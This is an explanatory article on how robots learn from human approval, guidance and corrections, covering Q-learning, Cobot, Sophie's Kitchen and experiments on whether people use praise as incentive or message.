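# Approval, disapproval and guidance: how robots learn from people who watch them work

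## How a robot learns from reward, and where a person comes in

In robotics, learning from human feedback is training in which a person watches a robot work and reacts to what it does, and the robot changes its later behaviour in response. The reaction may be a press on a button for "good" or "bad", a word of praise, or a frown that a camera picks up. Researchers also call the approach interactive reinforcement learning or shaping, a term from animal training. It appeals largely because people who could never program a robot, and would struggle to steer its arm through a task, can usually still see whether it is doing the job well.

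An approval signal is a person's judgement of a robot's behaviour as good or bad, sent while the robot operates. It may be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale. A designer has to decide what the signal stands for inside the learning program. The first designers took their answer from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible.

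### One cup, three states

A simple example is a kitchen robot whose only job is to put a dirty cup into the dishwasher. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) lay out the field's standard vocabulary for such problems in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A state is the information about the situation that is relevant to the robot's decision. This example needs only three states: cup on the table, cup in the gripper and cup in the dishwasher. An action is something the robot can do in a state. When the cup is on the table, the robot can pick it up or wait. When the cup is in the gripper, the robot can load it into the dishwasher or put it back. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, often a probability for each action. The reward is a number the robot receives after every action. Here, a designer would set it to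 +1 when the cup arrives in the dishwasher and to 0 at all other times.

Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less. At γ = 0.75, each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a quarter, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.75 now if it is one step away and 0.5625 if it is two steps away.

The action value or Q-value, Q[s,a], is the total future reward, with this discount, that the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. A robot that knew all its action values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It starts without knowing any. Q-learning, an algorithm that recurs throughout the work on human feedback, estimates them from experience by applying one rule after every action:

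Q[s,a] ← Q[s,a] + α(r + γ max Q[s',a'] − Q[s,a])

Here r is the reward just received, s' is the state the action led to, and max Q[s',a'] is the value of the best action available in that state. The sum r + γ max Q[s',a'] is a new estimate of what the action was worth. The rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate α, again between 0 and 1, sets how far.

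Let α be 0.3 and γ be 0.75, and let all values begin at zero. By luck the robot picks up the cup and then loads it. The pick-up brings no reward and leads to a state where every value is still zero, so its own value stays at zero. Loading brings r = +1, and since nothing follows it, the maximum is zero as well:

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The value of loading rises to 0.3. In the second round, picking up a cup also gains value, because it leads to a state where an action is now worth 0.3. The value of picking up becomes 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675, and the value of loading rises to 0.51 in the same round. After many rounds, loading settles near 1 and picking up near 0.75, so the robot has learned that picking up a cup is worthwhile even though that step never earned a reward itself.

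Learning this way is slow because the robot has to try actions of unknown value, commonly by choosing at random a small share of the time, and because the reward spreads back from the goal one step per round. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that basic methods may need millions of samples to find the best policy. A robot practising with real cups in a kitchen would break too many of them to collect that many samples.

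A person can shorten the process by supplying r. Suppose someone watches and presses "good" as soon as the gripper has closed on the cup. The rule stays the same. The press sets r = +1, which raises the value of picking up to 0.3 on the first attempt, compared with 0.0675 after two attempts without help.

### What a person can send

A person watching a robot can give it signals other than approval. These signals differ in how much information they give the robot and how much effort they require from the person, and Zhang and colleagues describe the methods in this field as different trade-offs between the two.

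An approval signal only judges the action the robot took. If nine actions were open to the robot and only one was right, a "bad" rules out one and leaves eight. But giving the signal takes little skill. Zhang and colleagues compare the person to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the level of a professional athlete but whose comments still help the athlete. The person does have to keep watching closely, because nobody can judge an action they did not see.

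Guidance is a human message about what the robot should do or attend to next. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, separates it from feedback by timing, since feedback comes "after the fact" and guidance comes before. Smiling at a robot after it has taken the right turn towards food is feedback, while proposing the turn before the robot has chosen is guidance. Guidance can be as loose as drawing attention to something. In Broekens's example, a child is stuck at the start of tying a shoelace, and an adult draws the child's attention to the two ends. In a kitchen, a person might point at the dishwasher. The person needs some idea of a good next step and has to convey it before the robot acts. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, make the same division by content, between signals about "how good the taken action was" and those about "what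 to do".

In a demonstration, the person performs the task, sometimes by moving the robot's own arm, and the robot records which action the person took in each state and learns to imitate it. This is the richest signal here because it supplies an action for every step. However, the person has to be able to do the task, which is demanding and for some tasks impossible. Even skilled demonstrations have a weakness. When a robot trained on them makes a small mistake, it lands in a situation they never contained, makes a larger mistake there, and drifts further off. If no demonstrator ever let the cup slip, the robot has no example of what to do with a slipping cup.

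Corrections address that gap. A person corrects a robot by showing or telling it how its behaviour should differ, for example by pushing the arm to the left, saying "lower", or taking the controls for a few seconds. People give these corrections in the situations that the robot's own errors produce. Correcting a robot requires the same attention as giving approval, and some of the skill needed for a demonstration.

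### The first systems

Engineers could use animal training as a model for training robots by approval alone. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that began with innate sequences of actions and learned several distinct tasks as its trainer reshaped those sequences with carefully timed reinforcements.

*Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) applied a technique used by professional animal trainers to an enhanced version of Aibo, Sony's four-legged robot dog. Its four authors included Ádám Miklósi, an ethologist in Budapest who worked with dogs and tamed wolves, and his student Enikő Kubinyi. The two had contacted Kaplan after Miklósi came across the robot, according to Discover's *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?* In clicker training, the trainer first pairs the click of a small noisemaker with food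 until the click works as a reward by itself. The click is then a secondary reinforcer, with food as the primary one, and is quick enough to mark the exact moment of a good movement.

The technique helps with behaviour that an animal or a robot would seldom produce unprompted. *Autonomous robot* (2006), a European patent on the robotic version, gives digging as an example. Waiting for the robot to dig of its own accord could take a long time, so the trainer splits the behaviour into stages within the robot's reach, first "sit", then "hello", then "dig", and uses the secondary reinforcer, normally many times, to bring the robot from one to the next. When the robot finally digs, the trainer applies the primary reinforcer and the robot "captures" the behaviour. The click can therefore steer the robot towards a new behaviour only by marking something it has already done. Kaplan and colleagues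 offered the method as a promising way to teach unusual behaviours and sequences of actions, and a first implementation could hardly support a stronger claim.

The same year, Blumberg and colleagues (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, applied clicker training to an animated dog. They wanted a character that people could train in real time, and they built it on reinforcement learning and the practical knowledge of animal trainers. The dog learned to treat patterns of sound as cues for actions, so trainers could choose their own spoken commands. It could also combine its existing movements into new ones.

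The largest of the early trials had started two years before with Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO. LambdaMOO was a text-only online world where users met in rooms, talked, and typed verbs to act on one another. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot among the first systems to include people in a reinforcement learning algorithm. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, had installed it in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held between five and twenty users. At first it only responded to what users did, but from 10 May 2000 it also acted unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: staying silent, raising a topic in one of four ways, starting one of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users sign up to a phrase), commenting on the mood of the room, or introducing two users to each other.

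Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at Cobot. Verbs that people already used with each other, such as "hug" and "spank", also counted, but with less weight. Cobot learned a separate policy from each user's signals and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for the users present. Isbell and colleagues kept the policies separate because they correctly guessed that a few enthusiasts would do most of the training, and they did not want those users' preferences to determine how Cobot behaved toward everyone in the room.

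In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. About one in twenty drew a reaction, for a total of 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. Of those users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, while one, "User M", gave 594. The program learned almost nothing for most people, and its policy stayed close to an even spread over the nine actions. It learned much more for the committed trainers. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for M eventually chose them with probability 0.99. "User S", with only 69 events, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and their probability rose from an initial 0.11 to 0.38. When M arrived, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls, and when M left it returned to a more even mix. Some users' preferences varied with the circumstances. One followed Cobot to its home, where it was generally alone, and trained it there with apparently different preferences.

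Yet the experiment looked like a failure by the usual measure. A reinforcement learner that improves should collect more reward over time, and Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a joke they enjoyed in May could annoy them by August. The team could not measure this and relied on their own experience of LambdaMOO. Their other explanation has better support. Users M and S both sent fewer signals of either kind as the months went by, while Cobot was learning to do what they liked. The team concluded that people who are content with a program's behaviour feel no need to keep praising it or to punish an occasional mistake. Akalin and Loutfi, who report the same decline among people who teach robots, attribute it to boredom and fatigue instead. We can't tell from the Cobot logs which explanation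 is right, because users would send fewer signals in either case.

Suppose the kitchen robot's reward came only from a person, and the program treated silence as r = 0. One successful loading that nobody praised would then lower the value of loading from 0.51 to 0.357. The robot would slowly unlearn any behaviour its trainer had stopped commenting on, which makes sense if the trainer has lost interest in the behaviour but not if the trainer is pleased with it.

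The clicker, the animated dog's trainer and the users of LambdaMOO all supplied the r in the update rule, and the designers of these systems all assumed that a human signal is a reward for what has just happened. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Cobot credited each reward or punishment to the unprompted action "most recently taken", after which the learning algorithm passed part of the credit back to earlier states and actions. Users sometimes rewarded a reply that Cobot had made to them, and the program still credited its last unprompted action. The team knew about these cases and treated them as noise. The rule also couldn't handle a "good" that a person meant for the next action, and would have raised the value of the previous one instead. Experiments from 2006 on showed that people do send such signals.

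## What people did with a reward button: the Sophie's Kitchen experiment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab questioned the assumption that people use a reward signal the way a learning algorithm is designed for. They built a computer game, *Sophie's Kitchen*, in which a player teaches a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake using only rewards. The game logged every reward alongside the robot's actions, so the researchers could compare each reward with what Sophie had just done.

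### A cake in 28 steps

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray start on the shelf. The robot can turn left or right, pick up an object in front of it, put an object down, or use the object it is holding on another one. It can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven.

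This small kitchen has about 10,000 states, because every combination of places and contents counts as a separate one, and each state allows between two and seven actions. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists a 28-action sequence that produces a cake, though other sequences also work. Even with only two choices at every step, a robot that chose at random would complete this sequence about once in 268 million attempts. Some mistakes also end the round. Putting the eggs in the oven, for example, is a "disaster", which brings a reward of −1 and returns everything to the shelf.

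Sophie learned by Q-learning, with α at 0.3 and γ at 0.75, the same values as for the kitchen robot and its cup. Thomaz and her colleagues chose this standard algorithm so that their findings would apply to other systems built on reinforcement learning. After each action, the program paused briefly so the player could respond, and it used any reward the player gave as r in the update rule. It also subtracted 0.04 for every step that did not reach the goal, to encourage short sequences.

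The researchers recruited 18 players by email on campus and paid each at least $5, and more if the robot did well in a final test. On a scale from 1 to 7, the players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, which the researchers considered above average for the public. The ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

A player could send a reward at any moment with the mouse. Pressing the mouse button opened a small box on the screen. Dragging up made the box greener and the reward more positive, dragging down made the box redder and the reward more negative, and releasing the button sent the reward as a number between −1 and +1. Sophie kept working in the meantime. If a player sent two rewards during one step, the program used only the later one.

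The researchers told the players that they could only send Sophie feedback, and could not tell her what to do or carry out any action themselves. Players could also attach a reward to an object by pressing the mouse button while pointing at it. The written instructions described this as a way of telling the robot "this is what I'm talking about". Thomaz added the option to find out whether people would rather comment on one part of a scene than on all of it. Attaching a reward to an object made no difference to Sophie's learning, because the program recorded the object but treated the reward like any other.

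Players trained the robot for as long as they liked. The researchers expected this to take 20 to 40 minutes. By their count, 17 of the 18 players taught Sophie the task.

### Rewards for actions not yet taken

If players had used object rewards purely as feedback, they would have rewarded objects Sophie had just handled. Thomaz and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each player's object rewards that went to the last object Sophie had used. For 8 of the 18 players, it was less than half.

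That result alone doesn't prove that these players were looking ahead. Pouring flour into the bowl involves two objects, and a player who then rewards the bowl is still judging the past, even if the flour counts as the last object used. So the researchers also looked at moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and a player gave a positive reward to an empty bowl or tray on it. Every round begins with the bowl and tray empty on the shelf, so there was no achievement to praise. The researchers argue that the reward could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. For well over half of the players, these made up a substantial part of all their rewards to the bowl and tray.

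This is an anticipatory reward, an approval signal given for an action the robot has not yet taken. Sophie's program, like Cobot's, credited it to the previous action. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, which achieves nothing, and the player sends +1 on the bowl to suggest picking it up. If all values are still at zero, and ignoring the small penalty for each step, the value of putting the spoon down rises to 0.3 while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The next time Sophie stands at the shelf holding the spoon, putting it down has the highest value of the available actions, so the player's sensible advice has taught the robot to repeat a useless movement.

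The interviews after the game support this reading of the log. Many players said they had used object rewards to show Sophie which object to use next, or which one to leave alone. Some added that this "didn't seem to work". Others said they had never understood what an object reward meant to the robot. According to Thomaz, the experimenter invited players to talk about the experience and asked no set questions. But the players had just filled in a questionnaire with the statement that the robot "understood where I was trying to direct it", which may have prompted some of them to describe their rewards as directions. The questionnaire can't have influenced the log, because they had already finished playing.

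### How much the guidance result can carry

The claim that a reward for an empty bowl or tray "could only" be guidance is slightly too strong. In the sequence Thomaz lists, the tray stays empty on the shelf until the twentieth action, and Sophie has to return to the shelf four times. A player pleased to see the robot turn back for the tray might press the button with the pointer on the tray. Others might have clicked on an object by accident when they meant to send a general message. But neither is likely to explain what 15 of the 18 players did, especially since many said they were trying to direct the robot.

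The object option is a more serious problem, because both measurements depend on it. Clicking on an object to show what a reward is about is very close to pointing, and people point at things they want someone to pick up. The option may therefore have encouraged players to give the guidance that the researchers found. When a player sent a reward without choosing an object, the researchers couldn't tell from the log whether it concerned the last action or the next one. We therefore can't use the experiment to work out what share of ordinary "good" signals is anticipatory. A robot with a plain approval button might receive fewer anticipatory signals than Sophie did, or it might receive just as many but nobody could recognise them.

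The players also had no other way to give guidance. The study shows that people will use a reward channel to give guidance when they have no other channel, even after being told that it is for feedback. It doesn't show that they prefer to give guidance that way. In the next version of the game, Thomaz and colleagues let players give guidance with a separate mouse button.

With a sample of only 18 players, the 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 18 is wide, from about 59% to 96%. Most people similar to these players would therefore send anticipatory rewards, but the exact proportion is uncertain. The players' knowledge of machine learning probably made them less likely to do this, since someone who knows how reinforcement learning works also knows that a reward refers to the past. People without that knowledge might send anticipatory rewards more often.

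A software error cut four players' sessions short on the first day of testing, so the researchers based some of their analysis on the 13 people who finished the task. They kept the shorter sessions in the measures of overall reward behaviour. The error is unlikely to have inflated the count of 15, because those four players had less time to reward an empty bowl.

People later behaved similarly when teaching a physical robot. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) had people teach a robotic dinosaur which toy buildings to knock down. The teachers could say whatever they liked, and they spoke before the robot acted, while it was showing what it intended to do, and after it had finished. They also changed what they said according to how well the robot had done so far. A reward whose meaning depends on the robot's history breaks another assumption of ordinary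 reinforcement learning, that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward.

The dinosaur study removes two of the doubts about Sophie, because the learner was a real machine and no object button prompted people to look ahead. However, people can express much more in free speech than through a reward. A person who says "the red one" before the robot moves is clearly giving guidance rather than praise. The study confirms that people comment on what a robot is about to do, but it doesn't show how often they would do so by saying only "good".

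*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment that kept the two kinds of message apart. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning watched a simulated car that was too weak to drive straight up a hill and had to rock back and forth to gain speed. Ten could only approve or disapprove of the car's last action, while the other ten could only tell it to go left or right next. The researchers explained the solution to everyone beforehand and checked each message against the best possible action.

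The students who advised the next action were right almost twice as often as those who judged the last one. Even if the advisers were always right, the judges would have been right only slightly more than half the time, about as often as a coin toss. Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions caused the judges' errors. Each student had half a second to respond, and an untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a late "no" often applied to a different action from the one the student meant. A late "left" was usually still correct, because the best direction stays the same for many steps. Approval meant for the next action would have caused the same kind of error, and the experiment couldn't distinguish early signals from late ones. The advisers also sent messages at almost twice the rate of the judges, but with ten people in each group that difference may be due to chance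 (p = 0.11).

### More praise than blame

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats rewards of +1 and −1 as equal and opposite. Sophie's teachers favored positive rewards, which made up 69.8% of a player's rewards on average. The researchers first assumed this was because Sophie improved, giving people more to praise. But most players were already sending more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of their sessions, well before the robot was behaving correctly.

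The design of the game may have contributed to the surplus of positive rewards. Thomaz told players that Sophie would automatically receive a negative message after every disaster and a positive one after every finished cake. A disaster takes only one bad move and a cake takes dozens of good ones, so in the early rounds the program probably gave more punishment than praise on the players' behalf. Anticipatory rewards also complicate the count, because a green box on an empty bowl counts as a positive reward even though the player may have had nothing to praise. Players used object rewards most early in training, when the surplus is hardest to explain by good behaviour.

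The later studies found the same imbalance. On average, 66.22% of the signals from each of the ten students who judged the simulated car were positive. Individual shares ranged from 57.14% to 100%, so all ten approved more often than they disapproved. Bignold and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards reward, but a share above half isn't enough to establish one, because a fair judge would also give mostly positive signals to a car that was mostly doing the right thing.

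Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had better control over what people saw. They recorded a physical robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it down in a marked place. Half of the recordings showed the robot succeeding or coming very close, and half showed it clearly failing. One version of the robot had a face with large eyes, designed to look cute, and the other had smaller eyes set higher up. Fourteen people watched two successes and two failures for each version, and pressed "p" for positive or "n" for negative as often as they wished.

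People gave both robots more positive signals than negative ones. They gave the plain robot an average of 1.71 positive signals for every negative one (63% positive) and the cute robot 2.65 (73%). Sophie's percentage falls between the two. The viewers varied widely, and the difference between the two faces fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.061), so the evidence for an effect of cuteness is only suggestive.

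This result also helps with the doubts about Sophie, because it shows that guidance can't account for all of the positive signals. The researchers had told the viewers that they would use the feedback later, so nobody had a reason to steer the robot's next movement. The viewers may still have been praising correct movements within a failed attempt, such as reaching for the toy before dropping it. That explanation is less plausible for an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone, which Eggers and colleagues describe. People in it judged a program that was learning to play Tetris, and 17% of them kept giving it positive feedback although it played terribly.

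A learning program therefore gets less information from "good" than from "bad". If a person presses "good" two times out of three while a beginner makes frequent mistakes in the kitchen, many of those presses do not mark a correct action.

### How players adjusted to the robot

Players gave rewards more and more often through the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to tire, because Cobot's users had sent fewer signals as the months went by. Over a whole session, players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and by the third quarter many were close to or above one reward per action. Players above that rate must sometimes have sent two rewards in one step. The program discarded the earlier one, so some feedback from the most active players never reached the learning algorithm.

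The researchers attribute the rise to a change in the players' understanding. Several players said they sent more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie did not visibly react to it. Many described the robot as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. That is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside, since the benefit of one round often becomes visible only when the next one starts. Giving more feedback later suited the algorithm badly, because rewards help such a learner more at the beginning.

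The log would look much the same if Sophie had given its teachers more correct actions to reward, because people who reward correct actions more readily than they punish wrong ones will send more signals as a robot improves. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, ran two experiments on what affects how often people give feedback. Eggers and colleagues cite that work for the finding that the lean towards positive signals grew as the learner got better. The interviews suggest that the teachers' understanding changed, but Sophie's improvement could have caused part of the rise.

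The results from Sophie's Kitchen don't really conflict with those from Cobot. Sophie's players worked for about half an hour towards a fixed goal, and their pay depended on the result, while Cobot's users had no task to finish. Feedback may well rise while someone is teaching a robot a task and fall once the robot has become part of daily life. A household robot would go through both periods.

Players also differed greatly in how much they used object rewards. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a study of human trainers, draws on differences like these to propose that a robot should allow explicitly for different training strategies and should read feedback as belonging to categories instead of as a number. Sophie's program did neither. It applied the same rule whether a player used a reward to point at the next object or to judge the last action.

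Many players tried object rewards early on but had given them up by the last quarter. They told the interviewer that these rewards "did not seem to be working", and they were right, since the program ignored the choice of object. They had worked this out from the robot's behaviour alone. Because many players had learned that the robot would not respond, the disappearance of object rewards late in a session's log doesn't mean that they no longer wanted to guide it.

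## Why people guide as well as judge

Many of Sophie's players used the reward button to indicate what Sophie should do next. Whether this is odd depends on what people think they are doing when they praise a learner. On the reinforcement account, they are offering an incentive, because the learner likes praise and will try to collect it. On the communication account, they are sending a message and expect the learner to work out what it means.

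*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with parents who give a toddler a sticker for using the toilet. The parents may expect the child, who loves stickers, to use the toilet again to get another. Or they may expect the child to know that stickers are given for a reason and to conclude that using the toilet was the right thing to do.

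An anticipatory reward makes sense as a message, which can be about the next action as easily as the last one, but it makes little sense as an incentive, because the learner has not yet done anything to earn it. Evidence for the communication account would therefore help to explain why people guide a robot through a channel meant for judgements.

### Two learners and a loop

Ho and his colleagues turned each account into a type of learner. A reward-maximising learner treats every signal as the r in the update rule and tries to collect as much as possible over time. An action-signalling learner treats every signal as evidence about the policy the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for each policy π that the teacher might be teaching and revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

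P(π | signals) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | π) × P(f₂ | π) × …

Each f is a signal between −1 and +1, and P(f | π) is how likely the teacher would be to send that signal after the learner's action if π were the target policy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) set this likelihood at 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) when the action matches the target policy and at 1/(1 + e^(2f)) when it doesn't.

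A full-strength "good" for picking up the cup has a likelihood of 0.88 if picking it up is right and 0.12 if it is wrong. If the kitchen robot begins with no preference between picking up the cup and waiting, this feedback raises the probability that picking it up is right from 50% to 88%. If the person then says nothing, f is 0, both likelihoods are 0.5, and the probability stays at 88%. The same silence would have made the Q-learning robot lose some of what it had learned.

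In many tasks, it's impossible to tell which type of learner a teacher has in mind. If the task is to press one lever once, both types need the same praise. They need different feedback when a task has several steps and the learner can return to where it started. A dog owner might praise the dog for every step along the path to the house and scold it for stepping into the flower bed. If the praise outweighs the scolding, the dog can walk up the path, cut back through the flowers and earn the praise again. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to its starting point with a net gain.

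A reward-maximising learner that gives enough weight to future rewards will keep going round such a loop and never enter the house. An action-signalling learner gains nothing from the loop, because it treats repeated praise for a step only as further evidence that the step is correct. Teachers who think of praise as an incentive should therefore avoid creating loops. If they do create one, they should break it when the learner starts to exploit it, either by praising the steps along the path less or by punishing the way back more. Teachers who think of praise as a message have no reason to avoid or break loops.

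### Training a dog to stay out of the garden

Ho and his colleagues tested this with a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right. The researchers were interested in the loop up, up, right, down, down, left, which takes the dog through the garden and back to the start. A teacher who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one will praise four of these six steps: the first three, which follow the path, and the last, which leaves the garden.

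The researchers chose dogs because people know them well but are unlikely to expect sophisticated reasoning from them. This made the study a harder test of the communication account, which holds only if teachers expect the learner to do some interpreting.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 different dogs take one step each. After each dog's step, the participants moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Each person's responses for the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 totals were positive.

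Teachers might have created these loops because they thought a dog cares only about the present moment, which would make a loop harmless. But when the researchers asked what a dog would prefer, 35 of the 39 thought it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Most people had therefore created loops that they themselves believed a dog would choose to follow.

Only some of these teachers behaved like the ideal sender of messages. In the 2019 analysis, 15 people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Eleven of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most of them understood the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. Their praise would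 still mislead the action-signalling learner, which would take "good" after a step away from the house as evidence that the step was correct. The experiment is stronger evidence against the reinforcement account than for this version of the communication account.

People might naturally see shocks and treats as incentives, and scolding and praise as messages. To test whether mixing physical and spoken responses had affected the result, the researchers gave 40 new people a scale with only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only spoken ones. The two groups used their scales in much the same way, and 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the spoken group created at least one loop.

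These people had judged isolated steps by dogs they would never see again, so they had no chance to adjust. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script, but its trainers believed it was responding to them. It improved steadily, walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, and went round the loop on day eight. The average total for the loop was now +0.67, and 24 of the 37 totals were positive.

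Another 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before it went round the loop. Their average total for the loop was only +0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), so we can't be confident that it still earned net positive feedback. Ho and his colleagues reply that a teacher who meant to break the loop would have pushed its total below zero. They also point out that people still praised the correct steps along the path, at about 0.43 on the scale, so other loops could have had positive totals, but the experiment did not test those. The decline in praise fits both accounts, because a dog that knows the way needs fewer messages, and a trainer using incentives would also phase out rewards for intermediate steps.

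### When the dog exploits the praise

The last three experiments tested the accounts more directly, because the learners actually learned. In every experiment, 180 people each trained one of six programs for ten days of up to ten steps. Two programs were action-signalling learners, and the other four maximised reward. Of those four, two learned by trial and error, as in Q-learning, and two planned ahead with a map of the tiles.

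The researchers first used simulated teachers to confirm that all six programs could learn the route. One simulated teacher punished every step into the garden or backwards along the path, and gave a high reward only when the dog entered the house from the path. Every program learned the route from this teacher, so people who treated praise as an incentive could have taught it this way.

The human teachers taught the whole route to the learners that treated feedback as a signal about their actions. The learners that maximised reward often learned only to stay on the path, where they kept collecting praise without entering the house. The planning programs, which are better at maximising reward, completed the route less often than the trial-and-error programs.

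The teachers also did not cut their praise when a learner exploited it. In the first of the three experiments, praise for the correct steps before the house was practically the same for the two types of learner (p = 0.86), with the planning programs receiving about 0.05 more on the scale than the trial-and-error ones. The dogs took a random step one time in five, which might have hidden what they had learned. In the second experiment they took no random steps, and the teachers still didn't cut their praise. The third replaced the dog with Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and the result was the same. Praise fell over the ten days in all three experiments, but no faster for learners that exploited it.

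This is the best evidence against the reinforcement account, but it doesn't rule out a teacher who intends to use incentives and is bad at it. Ho and his colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. In the experiment without random steps, people gave the reward-maximising dogs relatively more praise for steps close to the house, as would someone trying to lure a reluctant dog to the door with bigger treats. The simplicity of the remedy counts against this explanation. A teacher only had to stop praising a dog for walking up and down the path, and ten days should have been enough for many people to try that.

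Research on punishment gives some support that does not depend on loops. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without costing the offender anything to work as well as one that imposes a cost. If punishment worked only as an incentive, the one without a cost should do nothing. But that work was about how people influence each other, and Ho and his colleagues did not test robots either.

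The experiments show that people use praise as a message, but they don't show how often the message is about a future action. The teachers in the garden task could respond only after the dog had moved, so they couldn't send an anticipatory reward. Like Cobot, the action-signalling learner applies each signal to the action just taken, so it would credit an anticipatory reward to the wrong action.

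### Why interpretation pays

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners do better when they treat praise as information about their actions than when they treat it as a reward to maximize. Their argument depends on the difference between a reward and an action's value, which is the total reward the action is expected to lead to over time. A learner on its own has to estimate these values from experience, but a teacher often knows them already. If the learner takes praise as a report of an action's value, it can adopt the teacher's estimate and skip much of the trial and error.

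What the learner adopts can also last after the teacher has gone. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, but no longer reads the student's work after graduation. A student who wrote that way only for the praise would gradually stop, while one who took the praise as information about good writing would have no reason to change. The student may even come to enjoy clear writing for its own sake, thereby adopting the teacher's rewards as well as the teacher's estimates of value.

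The most relevant part of the argument for guidance is that a judgement of one step in a plan also carries information about the steps that follow. For example, a mother might scold her toddler for climbing onto a chair from which the child could reach a shiny butcher's knife on the kitchen counter. If the child understands the scolding as a comment on where the climb leads, the counter and the knife also become things to avoid, although the mother hasn't mentioned them. The child has no reason to avoid the refrigerator, which is just as close but isn't part of the plan. A player who praises the empty bowl is stating the next part of the plan directly, before the robot has acted.

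Interpretation would be useful for these reasons, but Ho and his colleagues describe the evidence that people have the necessary abilities as circumstantial. Much of it comes from studies of imitation. Eighteen-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something did what the adult was trying to do, although they had never seen it done. A more relevant study looked at food preferences. Children who received either stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards stopped than children who had received none. The effect of a reward can therefore outlast the reward, but the study doesn't show that children treat praise differently from other rewards, because the stickers worked as well.

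If coaching through praise and punishment depends on interpretation, it should be rare in animals that are poor at reading intentions. Field researchers have found few clear cases, though coaching may be hard to detect in the wild. Macaque mothers, for example, pucker their lips at their infants, apparently to encourage them to walk, but the infants who received the signal walked significantly more in only one of twelve weeks.

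*Social is special* treats the absence of feedback as no signal, which is why the student's habit survives. This is too simple, because Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observe that some human trainers use a lack of feedback to tell the learner something. If a trainer comments only on mistakes, silence means "right". Loftin and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that interpret a signal according to the trainer's strategy. The trainer is still communicating, but "good", "bad" and silence don't mean the same thing from every trainer.

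### Teaching as a collaboration

Thomaz and Breazeal use research on how adults teach children to explain why Sophie's players behave as they do. They describe teaching as a collaboration in which teacher and learner make each other's job easier. The teacher directs the learner's attention, arranges suitable experiences, supports the learner's attempts and keeps the task from becoming too complex. The learner shows what it has and hasn't understood, so the teacher knows what help to give.

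This explains guidance more directly than the garden experiments do. Good teachers routinely point out the right object before a child picks up the wrong one, instead of waiting to say "no". A player who has only a reward button will use it to guide as well as to judge.

Collaboration may also explain why the players preferred praise. They may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, or felt bad about sending negative signals, and a few said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal also consider a less social explanation, that players stopped punishing Sophie because it showed no reaction and seemed to ignore them. That could explain why punishment declined over a session, but not why most players preferred praise from the start.

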